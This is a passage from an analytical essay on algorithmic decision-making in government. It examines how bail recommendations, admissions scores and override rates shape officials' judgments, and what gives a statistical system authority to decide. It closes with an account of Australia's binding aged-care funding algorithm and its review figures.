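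The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't measure anyone's fear. The recommendation came from the legislature, and following it meant a large change. About 90% of cases qualified for lenient bail under the new law, whereas judges had been granting it in 32%. A cut-off of 4 instead of 14 would have matched the judges' existing practice. A judge who became more lenient may have done so because she thought elected lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy, and deferring to the law is part of her job.

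### How a recommendation becomes a default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out what happens when departing from a recommendation carries a personal cost. Without a recommendation, a judge who wants to minimise harm uses the detention threshold worked out earlier, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention. If she releases the defendant anyway and he commits a crime, she bears an extra cost, Δ, in criticism or lost votes. Her threshold becomes

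C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ).

If the two mistakes are equally bad and Δ is twice as large as either, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 1/4. After talking to the defendant and taking the recommendation into account, the judge might put his risk at 40%. She would release him if she cared only about the harm to him and to the public, but she detains him because Δ lowers the threshold.

This judge has weighed the output as supporters of advisory algorithms hope she would. She has used everything she knows, and her estimate of the risk may be excellent. But the recommendation has changed the consequences she would face for a mistake, so part of what she learned from the defendant has no effect on the decision. Telling her to "exercise independent judgment" wouldn't remove those consequences.

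McLaughlin and Spiess recommend that an algorithm give less often the recommendation that is risky for a judge to override, or give none when it is least certain. In their model, withholding a recommendation loses some information but lets the judge act on her own knowledge without worrying about overriding the algorithm. They derived this mathematically and did not test it in a court.

The model also gives reason to doubt a common defence of faulty systems, that their users have other information too. After Obermeyer and colleagues reported the bias in the hospital risk score, its manufacturer replied that the score was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients. But as Albright points out, Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, and the recommendation still changed their decisions.

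### A score with no recommendation

A bare score may have much less influence. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment during the 2022 admissions round at a selective American university. They trained two models to predict which applicants the university would admit, one on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers showed the admissions officers one score, chosen at random, without telling them which model it came from.

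If officers were following the score, applicants would have done better when officers happened to see the higher of the two models' scores. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which model's score they saw.

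That conclusion is a little too strong. The experiment rules out effects larger than about one percentage point, but officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. That isn't far below the effect in Kentucky. The researchers also found no effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 out of 10 with at least one model, which is more reassuring because the university admitted many more of them.

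The result also does not show that officers were catching the models' mistakes. The figures would be the same if officers had paid the scores little attention, or had used them but ignored differences of a point or two.

Still, the officers don't seem to have stuck closely to the score, unlike people under time pressure in laboratory experiments. The university gave them essays and recommendation letters, and told them that the score was a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention. It never used the score as a cut-off. Grimon and Mills found that Colorado social workers who saw a score but no proposed action also used their own judgment. Neither study varied these conditions, so we can't tell which of them mattered, but both offices gave staff other information to consider and no default decision to depart from.

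### Following the output for some people only

Officials may also follow an output selectively. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, which the researchers call *selective adherence*. The source of the prediction made no significant difference.

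Suppose the rent fund's system wrongly refuses 100 applicants in each of two ethnic groups. Officers correct 40 of these mistakes in the first group but only 20 in the second, because they expect people in the second group to fall behind on their rent and so aren't surprised when the system refuses them. This leaves 60 wrong refusals in the first group and 80 in the second. Both groups are better off than if the system's decisions were binding, but the officers have created a gap between them that wasn't in the system's decisions.

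It isn't clear how common this is among officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made the civil servants more careful. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Albright found that judges in Kentucky departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones. But they also cite a study of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which workers reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and White children were referred for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Grimon and Mills likewise report that access to the score reduced child-protection surveillance of Black children.

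So an agency can't assume that officials will make an algorithm's results fairer or less fair. It has to compare their overrides across groups, which it can do only if it keeps both the algorithm's original output and the final decision.

### What an override rate can show

Agencies that want to show that their staff make the decisions often cite how frequently staff depart from the algorithm's output. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied overrode 18% of recommendations. In Kentucky, lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46% for the defendants to whom the recommendation applied, so judges still departed from it in roughly 54% of cases. By this measure the Kentucky judges would appear highly independent, even though the recommendation had strongly influenced them.

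Staff may override few recommendations because they approve everything, or because the system makes few mistakes and they find most of them. Frequent overrides can be a sign of careful review, but staff may also dislike the system or disagree with the people who chose the threshold. In Kentucky, the state wanted far more lenient bail than judges had been granting, so many overrides probably had nothing to do with errors in the risk score.

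Imagine three offices that each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 3 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Right outputs overridden | 47 of 950 | 10 of 950 | 455 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's staff override almost at random, while B's catch most of the algorithm's mistakes. Office C's staff catch even more mistakes but also reverse nearly half of the correct outputs. An auditor who saw only the override rates in the bottom row couldn't tell A from B and would probably praise C for its independence.

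The useful comparison is between the first two rows. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) made a similar comparison at a child welfare hotline, where the screen sometimes showed the wrong risk score. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misstated the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. That difference is much better evidence of real review than any override rate. Most agencies would struggle to repeat the comparison because they have no list of their system's mistakes, but they could slip test files with known errors into the ordinary workload and count how many of the errors staff notice.

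Even comparing right and wrong outputs can miss a change in how officials decide. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which risk assessments changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to their other aims. A judge who sees a risk score for every defendant may start to think mostly about risk and less about what jail would do to the defendant's family. She might catch every faulty score and still decide differently than before, though no one asked her to.

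### Green's case against required oversight

Many governments allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that people are mostly unable to catch an algorithm's mistakes and correct its biases, as these policies require. He also argues that because the policies are based on the assumption that people can do this, they make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can then answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

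A journalist might discover that the rent fund's model does badly for seasonal workers. The council could reply that an officer checks every refusal. If a fruit picker then lost her home after a wrong refusal, the officer named on the letter would get the blame, although the officer had ninety seconds for the file and no say in the questions on the form.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment is a small example of how oversight can make a system more acceptable without making it better. Participants chose the algorithm over another person 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in their final predictions (48 out of 100, against 41), although these predictions were slightly less accurate.

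But Green's first claim is too sweeping. The hotline workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and the Colorado teams used their score without automatically following it. Review can work when officials have information of their own, such as a new allegation, and time to use it. That is a good reason to try designing review better before giving up on it.

This reply doesn't refute his second claim. An official who reviews cases one at a time can correct a wrong score, but she can't easily correct a system that predicts the wrong thing for everyone. The hospital doctors, for example, did little to offset a score that measured cost instead of illness. Lee and colleagues, whose results are among the more favourable to human discretion, also warn against reading those results as a general endorsement of keeping a human in the loop.

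Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval for both before it adopts the system. Supporters of better-designed review could accept most of that. The rent fund would have to test whether its officers can find wrong refusals in ninety seconds per case. If they can't, the council could give them more time. It could instead keep the limit and stop describing the officers as a safeguard, but it would then have to defend the system's refusals as its own.

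## Whether accuracy gives a right to decide

If the council defends its system's refusals as its own, it has to tell Joan Dunne what entitles a system to settle her case. The obvious answer is that it makes fewer mistakes than the officers do. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. The system decides these cases more accurately than officials do.
2. Whoever or whatever decides most accurately should have the final say.
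3. So the system should have the final say.

Court files can support the first premise but not the second, which is about who ought to hold power. Few people accept the second premise in other settings. A retired detective in the public gallery may be better than the jurors at telling who is guilty, but no court would let her return the verdict.

### Expertise and authority

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that someone has the right to be in charge because they know best. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising which ones are. But even a brilliant surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

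Estlund argues that expertise can't replace consent, because people disagree about who the experts are. If knowing the truth were enough to justify ruling, followers of the true religion, whichever it is, should rule everyone who mistakenly doubts it. He would require any justification of political power to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Unreasonable views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule, don't count. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he applied this requirement to a proposal to give economists more votes. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, and Estlund thinks this is enough to defeat the proposal, even if their doubts are mistaken.

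Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) cites other critics who doubt that there is a principled way to decide which points of view count.

Estlund was writing about rule over a whole society, where experts would have to know what is just. A forecast of eviction orders is easier to check than a claim about justice. A citizen who doubts the rent fund's scores can compare them with the court files, and if the scores prove accurate, she has little reasonable ground to doubt them. But she can still reasonably doubt that eviction orders were the right thing to predict, or that 0.35 was the right cut-off. Estlund's objection is therefore much stronger against letting analysts make those choices than against trusting their forecasts.

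He still thinks accuracy matters. If a fair procedure were enough, a country could replace its elections with a coin toss, which gives everyone equal influence because no one has any. His model is the jury trial, where a jailer must not release a prisoner just because he thinks the verdict was wrong. The verdict binds the jailer partly because trials tend to get things right. On this view, a public procedure needs some accuracy to have authority, but it doesn't need to be the most accurate one available, and its decisions can bind people even when they are mistaken.

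Viehoff distinguishes two meanings of "the experts should rule." One is that people have a duty to obey experts because they are experts. The other is that experts should fill offices whose authority has some other source. Suppose a city's chief engineer may order people out of an unsafe building. Their duty to leave comes from the post she holds. The city should try to appoint a good engineer, but if it appoints a mediocre one, people must still obey him rather than the better candidate. Viehoff rejects the first claim in politics, mainly because citizens can't reliably tell which experts to obey. He also doubts that experts have any right to office, but says that people who design institutions may take expertise into account.

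The rent fund's system is like a candidate for the engineer's job. Its accuracy gives the council a reason to appoint it but doesn't entitle its vendor to the appointment. So the argument for binding output needs a different second premise, that a body already entitled to settle these cases may give the final say to the most accurate procedure, provided this wrongs nobody.

Another argument avoids Estlund's objection by starting from the officials' failings. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however good it would be for them. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", roughly that incompetence can disqualify a person from holding power over others even if competence doesn't qualify anyone. A defendant could cite this tenet as a reason to want a bail judge off his case if her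 decisions are worse than random, but he would need a further argument to show that a formula should replace her rather than a better judge.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Even a body with every right to choose its procedures might wrong people by choosing one they can't understand. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, makes this argument about "algocracy", his word for government organised around algorithms that structure and limit what people can do within it. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. A court that tortured witnesses to reach more accurate verdicts would fail on procedure, and one that listened respectfully and then decided badly would fail on results. His argument runs:

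1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with room. This saves space and time, and the workers know the system's purpose, but none of them could find a book without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decision-making could likewise produce good results that nobody can trace. He thinks taxpayers need to know more than that a system picks out likely evaders. They must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not every detail.

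The second premise is much truer of some systems than of others. A defendant can understand a bail score that adds up points for nine factors better than he can understand a judge's hunch. Danaher expects opacity because of trade and government secrecy, machine learning that even its programmers struggle to interpret, and the layering of one piece of software on another. A city can avoid all of these by choosing a simple published formula, though it may be less accurate.

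Participation is harder to assess. Dunne did little more than answer the officers' questions, and the public had no part in their decisions. The public could argue about a published formula before anyone applies, but Dunne might have less chance to be heard after she applies.

Danaher concedes that such systems may produce better results, and perhaps fairer ones if they reduce officials' unconscious bias. He concludes that their opacity is a serious loss to weigh against those gains. He is pessimistic about avoiding it, because dismantling the systems would give up the benefits and he doubts that human review alone would restore understanding.

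Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity is not wrong in itself and makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of duties that rulers owe the public. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant way. This argument is a serious problem for objections to rule by an algorithm, but it helps a council less, because the council still has duties to its residents after it buys software. If the council owes Dunne an explanation, using a system that can't give one doesn't remove that duty.

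### Reasons that a person can contest

Suppose the council replaces its model with a complicated one that gets 85% of cases right, compared with 80% for its officers. In one case, the new system wrongly refuses Dunne, and nobody can say which facts on her form made the difference. In another, an officer named Peter Marsh wrongly refuses her and writes that she can move in with her brother. He sincerely believes this, but her brother emigrated in March.

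Marsh's letter is more useful to her because she can respond with proof that her brother has left, and an honest office will then have to reconsider. The system's letter gives her nothing to answer. She may also feel that an office which makes such a decision without telling her why is not treating her as an equal, and Danaher's case for comprehension is based on the same idea.

The best reply is that people want reasons chiefly because reasons help them get mistakes corrected, and the system makes fewer mistakes. In 1,000 cases it makes 150 and the officers make 200. If nobody can correct the system's mistakes, the officers match it only if their explanations lead to at least 50 corrections, a quarter of their errors, after subtracting any right decisions that the appeal panel overturns. Appeals can overturn many right decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does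 you wrong* imagines wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved, and human reviewers who give in. The article concludes that review should look at how well the whole tool performs and can improve, as well as at single cases.

An audit of the whole tool would not help Dunne, however, if it found that the tool was working as well as expected. Marsh's letter would not help her either if the brother was not his real reason for refusing her. If Marsh was tired and gave the first explanation that came to mind, he may well find another when she disproves it. Sincere reasons are useful to an applicant only if the office must reverse the decision when they prove false.

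The system could offer some of the same protection by listing the facts it used and scoring her again if one was wrong. That would correct a mistyped income, but not a model that gives income too much weight or takes no account of brothers.

The objection therefore shows that, even if a system makes the first decision, someone must be able to give reasons for the result, hear a reply and change the result. This rules out output that is both final and unexplained. If a council dropped this requirement because its system was right in 99% of cases, people in the remaining 1% would have no way to show that the system was wrong.

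### Judgment of the individual

Dunne might also complain that the score is not really about her. It reports what happened to other tenants whose forms looked like hers.

In *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, Holm (2023) develops this complaint from a puzzle in legal philosophy. A hundred prisoners are in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. Nobody knows which one didn't take part. Hank is one of the prisoners, so there is a 99% chance that he is guilty, yet most scholars would not convict him on that evidence. Most people would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time, although the chance of a mistake is higher.

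Philosophers explain the difference in several ways. One is that a witness's testimony is sensitive to the truth. If Hank had stood aside, the witness would probably not have said that he attacked the guard, but the figure of 99% would have been the same. Another is that a mistake by the witness would need an explanation, such as poor light or a grudge. If Hank turned out to be the innocent prisoner, there would be nothing to explain, because one of the prisoners had to be innocent.

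Holm extends this from punishment to handing out benefits and burdens:

1. Some fact about a person makes them deserve the resource, such as being ill or being at risk of abuse.
2. An institution should therefore act on a justified belief about whether that fact holds.
3. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify such a belief about an individual.
4. A system that has only statistical evidence can't meet this standard.
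5. So it should not make the decision on that evidence alone.

The best reply, which Holm takes from the philosopher David Enoch and his co-authors, is to ask whether you would choose for your own children courts that convict only on evidence philosophers approve of, or courts that use less respectable evidence but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and his co-authors think we would choose the second. Holm answers that a legitimate decision needs the right kind of evidence as well as accuracy. But his argument seems to rule out using software to screen diabetics for eye disease at a clinic that is short of specialists, and he finds that hard to accept. He concludes that there is a reason not to rely on statistics alone, but that other values can outweigh it.

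In one of Holm's examples, a child-protection hotline scores a call about a girl called Hannah at 3 out of 10, meaning that three in ten such children are being mistreated, and nobody visits her. Holm assumes a threshold that maximises the share of correct decisions. If missing a mistreated child were four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold would be 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and someone would visit. A reader who is shocked by Hannah's case may be objecting to the threshold rather than to the use of statistics.

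The argument also depends on what the institution needs to know. Whether Hank attacked the guard is a fact about the past that someone could have witnessed, whereas next year's eviction hearings haven't happened yet. Even after a long talk with Dunne, an officer who predicts her future also has to rely on how things usually turn out for tenants in trouble. But if the council refuses her because she "gave up a suitable home without good reason", it is judging something she did, and it should find out why she left.

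In the hard case, Holm's standard favours Marsh to some extent, because he at least had evidence about Dunne's own family, so his belief could have been justified even though it was false. Whether that outweighs the system's extra accuracy depends on what the refusal expresses. Evidence about the person should count for a great deal when a decision blames or punishes them, but when it rations eye appointments, most patients would probably prefer the procedure that misses fewer cases of blindness.

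Solove and Matsumi describe a version of this complaint in *State v. Loomis*, where a defendant objected that his COMPAS score rested partly on other people's reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information". That is a reasonable defence of an advisory score but not of a binding one, because no judge would weigh a binding score alongside other information.

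*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) turns the complaint into a three-part test: how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm a mistake would do. Dunne's claim to have someone look at her case is fairly strong on that test, because the form contains little about her, her score is close to the cut-off, and she could lose her home.

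### Someone to answer for mistakes

If Marsh makes a wrong decision, Dunne can complain about him and his manager can question him. He can explain his decision, apologise and check on the brother next time. Software can't do any of this in a way that means much, and if its output is binding, the officer who posts the letter can truthfully say that she had no choice.

Supporters of binding output can reply that the council becomes answerable instead, which is an improvement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argued that an agency can blame the official who nominally has the final say. It cannot do so once the official has no say. The agency chose the system and the cut-off, and it can correct a fault for every applicant at once, whereas what Marsh learns from a mistake improves only Marsh's decisions.

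This works well for faults that affect many people but less well for isolated mistakes, because a council that expects 150 errors in 1,000 cases can tell each of the 150 people affected that the system performed as planned. Dunne still loses her home, so she needs an official whose job is to put her case right even if nobody was to blame and the system needs no fixing. Manchanda and colleagues found that simple formulas could describe most magistrates' decisions, but they still insist on this kind of recourse when the algorithm is wrong, the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual.

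In the hard case, who makes the decision matters more for blame than for repair. Dunne can hold Marsh responsible in a way that she can't hold a model responsible. But if he was sincere and reasonably careful, punishing him would be unfair and would not pay her rent. It matters more to her that someone has the power and money to reverse the refusal, and a council can provide that under either arrangement.

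### The case against insisting on a person

All these complaints can be made against human decision-makers too. Coglianese and Lai argue that government already runs on algorithms, both in officials' brains and in the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. Nobody can inspect the algorithms in officials' brains, and the procedures suffer when members leave the work to others. If opacity makes a decision illegitimate, many ordinary human decisions are illegitimate too.

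In Harris County, a decision can depend heavily on which magistrate makes it. Manchanda and colleagues estimate that one pair of magistrates there would disagree in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. A right to a human decision would give a young defendant a decision by one of the county's magistrates, but no say in which one.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he accepts that automated decisions have flaws but wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". Engineers can improve a system over time, and he sees no reason to prefer people unless the system's errors are harder to cure than theirs. Psyche's article describes a claim to be "treated by a well-calibrated instrument" in place of a right to a human decision. Huq concedes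 that machines may not be able to make some decisions as well as people can.

This argument is persuasive against a right to have a person decide every case from scratch, but less so against a right to have a person review the decision. The promised improvement also depends on somebody continuing to measure errors, which is harder once binding outputs have removed the decisions that would reveal them. Coglianese and Lai don't call for wholesale automation. They would have officials compare a system with current staff and check that the task meets the basic conditions for successful machine learning.

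### When a legislature adopts a formula

The simplest answer to "what makes you boss?" is that a law does. Legislatures often bind officials to formulas. A pension office, for example, pays everyone from the same age, even if a bricklayer of 66 is more worn out than a lawyer of 68. Few people think this usurps anyone's judgment, because elected representatives chose the age and can change it. If they may set a pension age, it is hard to see why they could never enact a points score that predicts something.

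But when a legislature writes a points score into a statute, it makes the rule itself. If it instead adopts a model that analysts retrain every year, it delegates the rulemaking, and the boundary between grant and refusal can move without a vote. American administrative law has dealt with this kind of delegation for about a century, because Congress often gives power to agencies that know more than it does.

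Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from that law for a different problem, the use of AI systems to govern AI. The doctrines he describes also fit public decisions about individuals quite well. Applied to the rent fund, they would require something like this:

| Principle in American administrative law | What the council would have to specify |
|---|---|
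| Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow | The fund's aim, the event the score predicts, and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other |
| Congress must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance | That the output binds officers; a general power to "use technology" would not do |
| An agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, not ones it thinks of later | Which facts the system may use, and what a refusal letter must explain |
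| An agency must announce a proposed rule and consider public comments | When it will publish the model and cut-off, and which later changes need fresh consultation |
| Courts check how an agency reached its decision, even when they can't judge whether it was right | Who may review the model and single refusals, and which records they can see |

The first row matters most. If the law provides grants for households "at risk of homelessness" without defining the phrase, the analysts define it when they choose to predict eviction orders. A tenant who moves onto a relative's sofa without an eviction order then loses the law's protection because of a choice that looked technical. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that give them their powers because, in Caputo's summary, deference had left agencies with too much autonomy and too little oversight.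 A council has at least as much reason to be wary of an interpretation hidden in training data.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and this area of American law is changing quickly. The law also governs what Congress may delegate to agencies, so a city council elsewhere would face different rules. Still, the American requirements are sensible conditions for any elected body that wants to delegate decisions without losing control of them.

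Lawful adoption gives a formula the authority that accuracy alone could not. It doesn't make the formula good, just as a lawful verdict doesn't make a prisoner guilty, and Estlund accepts that there must be limits to the injustice people must tolerate from a proper procedure. If a parliament enacted, by a large majority, a score that was neither explained nor open to appeal, Dunne would have the same complaint against the parliament that she now has against the council.

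### What people accept

Public bodies also want to know whether people will accept such decisions. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) tested how much people's reactions depend on who seems to be deciding. They showed 179 online workers in the United States ten loan applicants each, with a prediction of whether each applicant would repay. About half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest read that a statistical model had made the same predictions.

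Eight of the ten applicants repaid their loans, but the assessor had wrongly predicted that four of those eight would not. For some participants, the four mistakes were split equally between men and women, while for others they affected every woman who repaid and no men.

At the end, participants rated the model lower than the analyst on accuracy (by 0.27 standard deviations), fairness (0.33) and how well they understood it (0.41). The largest gap (0.53) was on whether their own bank should use it. The gap in understanding is odd, since both groups had the same information.

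The two groups did not differ significantly before the first mistake. A gap opened afterwards, mainly when the mistake was part of the pattern against women. Participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model. Two people who had watched the analyst wrongly reject every creditworthy woman called the analyst fair in their written comments.

These participants were bystanders judging invented loan decisions, so the results may not carry over to people whose own rent is at stake. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, by contrast, usually chose the algorithm over a human. One possible reason for the difference is that people are happy to use an algorithm until they see it make a mistake. Earlier studies cited by Mok and colleagues found that people accept algorithms more readily when they have some control over them. Those studies also found that people rate an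 algorithm as fairer when the outcome favours them, even if the algorithm is obviously biased against a group.

None of this settles whether an algorithm's decisions are legitimate. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision as rightful, but not justified legitimacy, which is whether they have good grounds to. In the loan experiment, the fairness ratings can't have reflected how fair the outcomes were, because the outcomes were identical. Participants may have cared about something else that matters, such as whether anybody could answer for the decision, or they may have expected less of a person than of an algorithm. Estlund's test of acceptability also depends on what could be accepted from reasonable points of view rather than on a poll, since a majority can be unreasonable or badly informed.

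A council still has to care about perceptions, since people who think the rent fund is a lottery run by a computer may not apply. But the easiest and worst way to improve those perceptions is to have an officer sign each refusal without giving her the time or power to change it. If the loan results hold for public offices, her signature could make the refusals look fairer.

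## Public systems whose output was made binding

The rent fund is invented, but several governments have made a real system's output binding. In November 2025 Australia stopped assessors from changing the level of older people's home care funding that its software produces. Within a year the Senate had voted to restore that power, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had found that the health department administered the system unreasonably.

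Whether a case proves that binding output fails depends on who chose the values built into the system, whether anyone had shown that it was more accurate than human assessors, and whether people could find and correct its mistakes. The answers are different for Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered welfare payments, for the score that allocates livers for transplant in the UK, and for automated tax assessment in Germany.

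### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

An older Australian who wants help at home, such as nursing, cleaning or physiotherapy, sees an assessor, who fills in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. It contains 11 clinically validated tests, including some for mobility, memory and depression, and the assessor uses the relevant ones. Software then works out whether the person qualifies for ongoing help. For the Support at Home programme, it also assigns one of eight funding levels, which ranged from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme began. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

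Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm:

1. what the person is able to do;
2. how much of the help they need they already get;
3. "compounding factors" that make their care more complicated than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

Two men who can't shower alone might therefore get different levels because one of them lives with a daughter who helps him.

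The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, which is right for the first two layers. The government's Aged Care Rules spell out both. The third layer is a simple statistical model that uses regression equations, which the Rules leave out.

Assessors used to have more freedom to override the result. Since 1 November 2025, a new edition of their manual has required them to accept it whenever they recommend ongoing home support, so an assessor can't move someone from level 3 to level 4. They may still override it to recommend residential care or one of a few short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The software prompts them for a reason each time, and the department said it would monitor how often they override the result. In its briefing notes, the department allowed no exception for First Nations people but advised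 assessors to use culturally appropriate tests.

An official called a delegate formally approves each level of home support but can't change it. The output is therefore binding for home support, subject to appeal. The older person has 28 days to ask the department for a review, and a delegate who finds an error in the assessment has 42 days to request a correction.

### Consistency and 22,000 assessments

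The department told assessment organisations that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and leave no room for another result, so assessors had to comply. The government, which makes the Rules, wrote them that way mainly for consistency. Money for aged care is limited, and the department wanted people with similar needs to get similar funding, whoever assessed them.

A binding result removes some of the inconsistency between assessors, which is a serious reason to have one. But it removes only their disagreement about the last step, assigning a level. Assessors still have to judge how well a person walks and how much help they get from neighbours, and if assessors judge differently, the algorithm may assign the same person different levels. An assessor who thinks a level is too low may even be tempted to go back and describe the person as frailer, which would also make the records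 less reliable. A formula can also be consistent but give everyone too little funding. An expert critique in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, warned that the algorithm's funding might be systematically lower than experts would recommend.

The department also needed to show that the results were right. Its briefing notes included the question of how anyone could know this once assessors had lost discretion over them. The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments, assessors still used clinical judgement when filling in the questionnaire, and the department would monitor the results.

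The 22,000 assessments came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, which the department used to collect data for designing the funding levels. It commissioned the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside ordinary funding assessments. Taylor Fry did not review the model, and it said that whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside its scope. It advised running such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. It also said that an important consideration in its opinion was that the department could keep a person in charge of the final funding decision. The department later removed that safeguard for home support.

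Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. A few hundred cases may be enough to estimate an average effect, but they are a weak basis for checking results for someone with an unusual combination of conditions.

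The pilot also recorded which services assessors recommended, and the department was still working out how to translate those services into money. If it later fitted the funding levels to these recommendations, the algorithm was based on the judgment of the same profession that its output now overrides, so agreement with assessors could not show that it was more accurate than they were.

According to the Aged Care Guide (2026), officials told the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction and that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. The department has since pointed to the pilot and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it says informed changes to the algorithm. These claims are compatible because assessors tried earlier versions of the questionnaire on many thousands of people, which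 doesn't test the final formula.

No later event shows which level someone should have had, but the department could have compared the formula's results with independent clinicians' assessments, or checked whether people at each level later went into hospital more often than expected. According to the critique in Aged Care Insite, no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people receive or what happens to them. Its claim that the errors in the 11 tests compound is only partly right, because independent errors partly cancel out. If each score has an independent error of about one point, the sum of all 11 has a typical error of about 3.3 points, not 11. But even a small error can move someone close to a cut-off to a different level.

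### What the review figures can't show

While the Senate was considering a bill to restore the override, the Aged Care Guide reported how the department's internal reviews had ended:

| Result of the review | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

The department changed 132 of the 224 decisions it finished reviewing (59%), which is 24% of all 541 requests. Aged Care Insite (2026) quotes Sam Rae, the aged care minister, as saying that assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. Measured against that total, the department changed about one in 1,900. A critic of the tool could cite the 59%, and a supporter could cite the one in 1,900.

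None of these figures is an error rate, because the department reviews only the cases of people who ask, and some people with wrong results may not know what level they should have had. Nobody has reported why 215 people withdrew. Some may have got what they wanted another way, and others may have given up. The review figures are compatible with the tool being wrong for 1% of those 250,000 people, which is 2,500 people, or for 20%, which is 50,000.

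The figures may also miss errors in the formula. If the Rules bind the reviewer as tightly as they bind the delegate, a review can correct an answer that an assessor entered wrongly but not a formula that gives the answer too little weight. The 132 changed decisions would then mostly reflect assessors' mistakes or changes in the facts since the visit.

Individual complaints at least show what the worst mistakes may look like. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a family's complaint to the Ombudsman about a mother with a progressive neurological disease. The system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her substantial needs. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Providers earn more when their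 clients have higher levels, and they went looking for bad cases, so their list can't show how common such cases are. But it would have been useful to a department that wanted to find faults in its formula.

### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate

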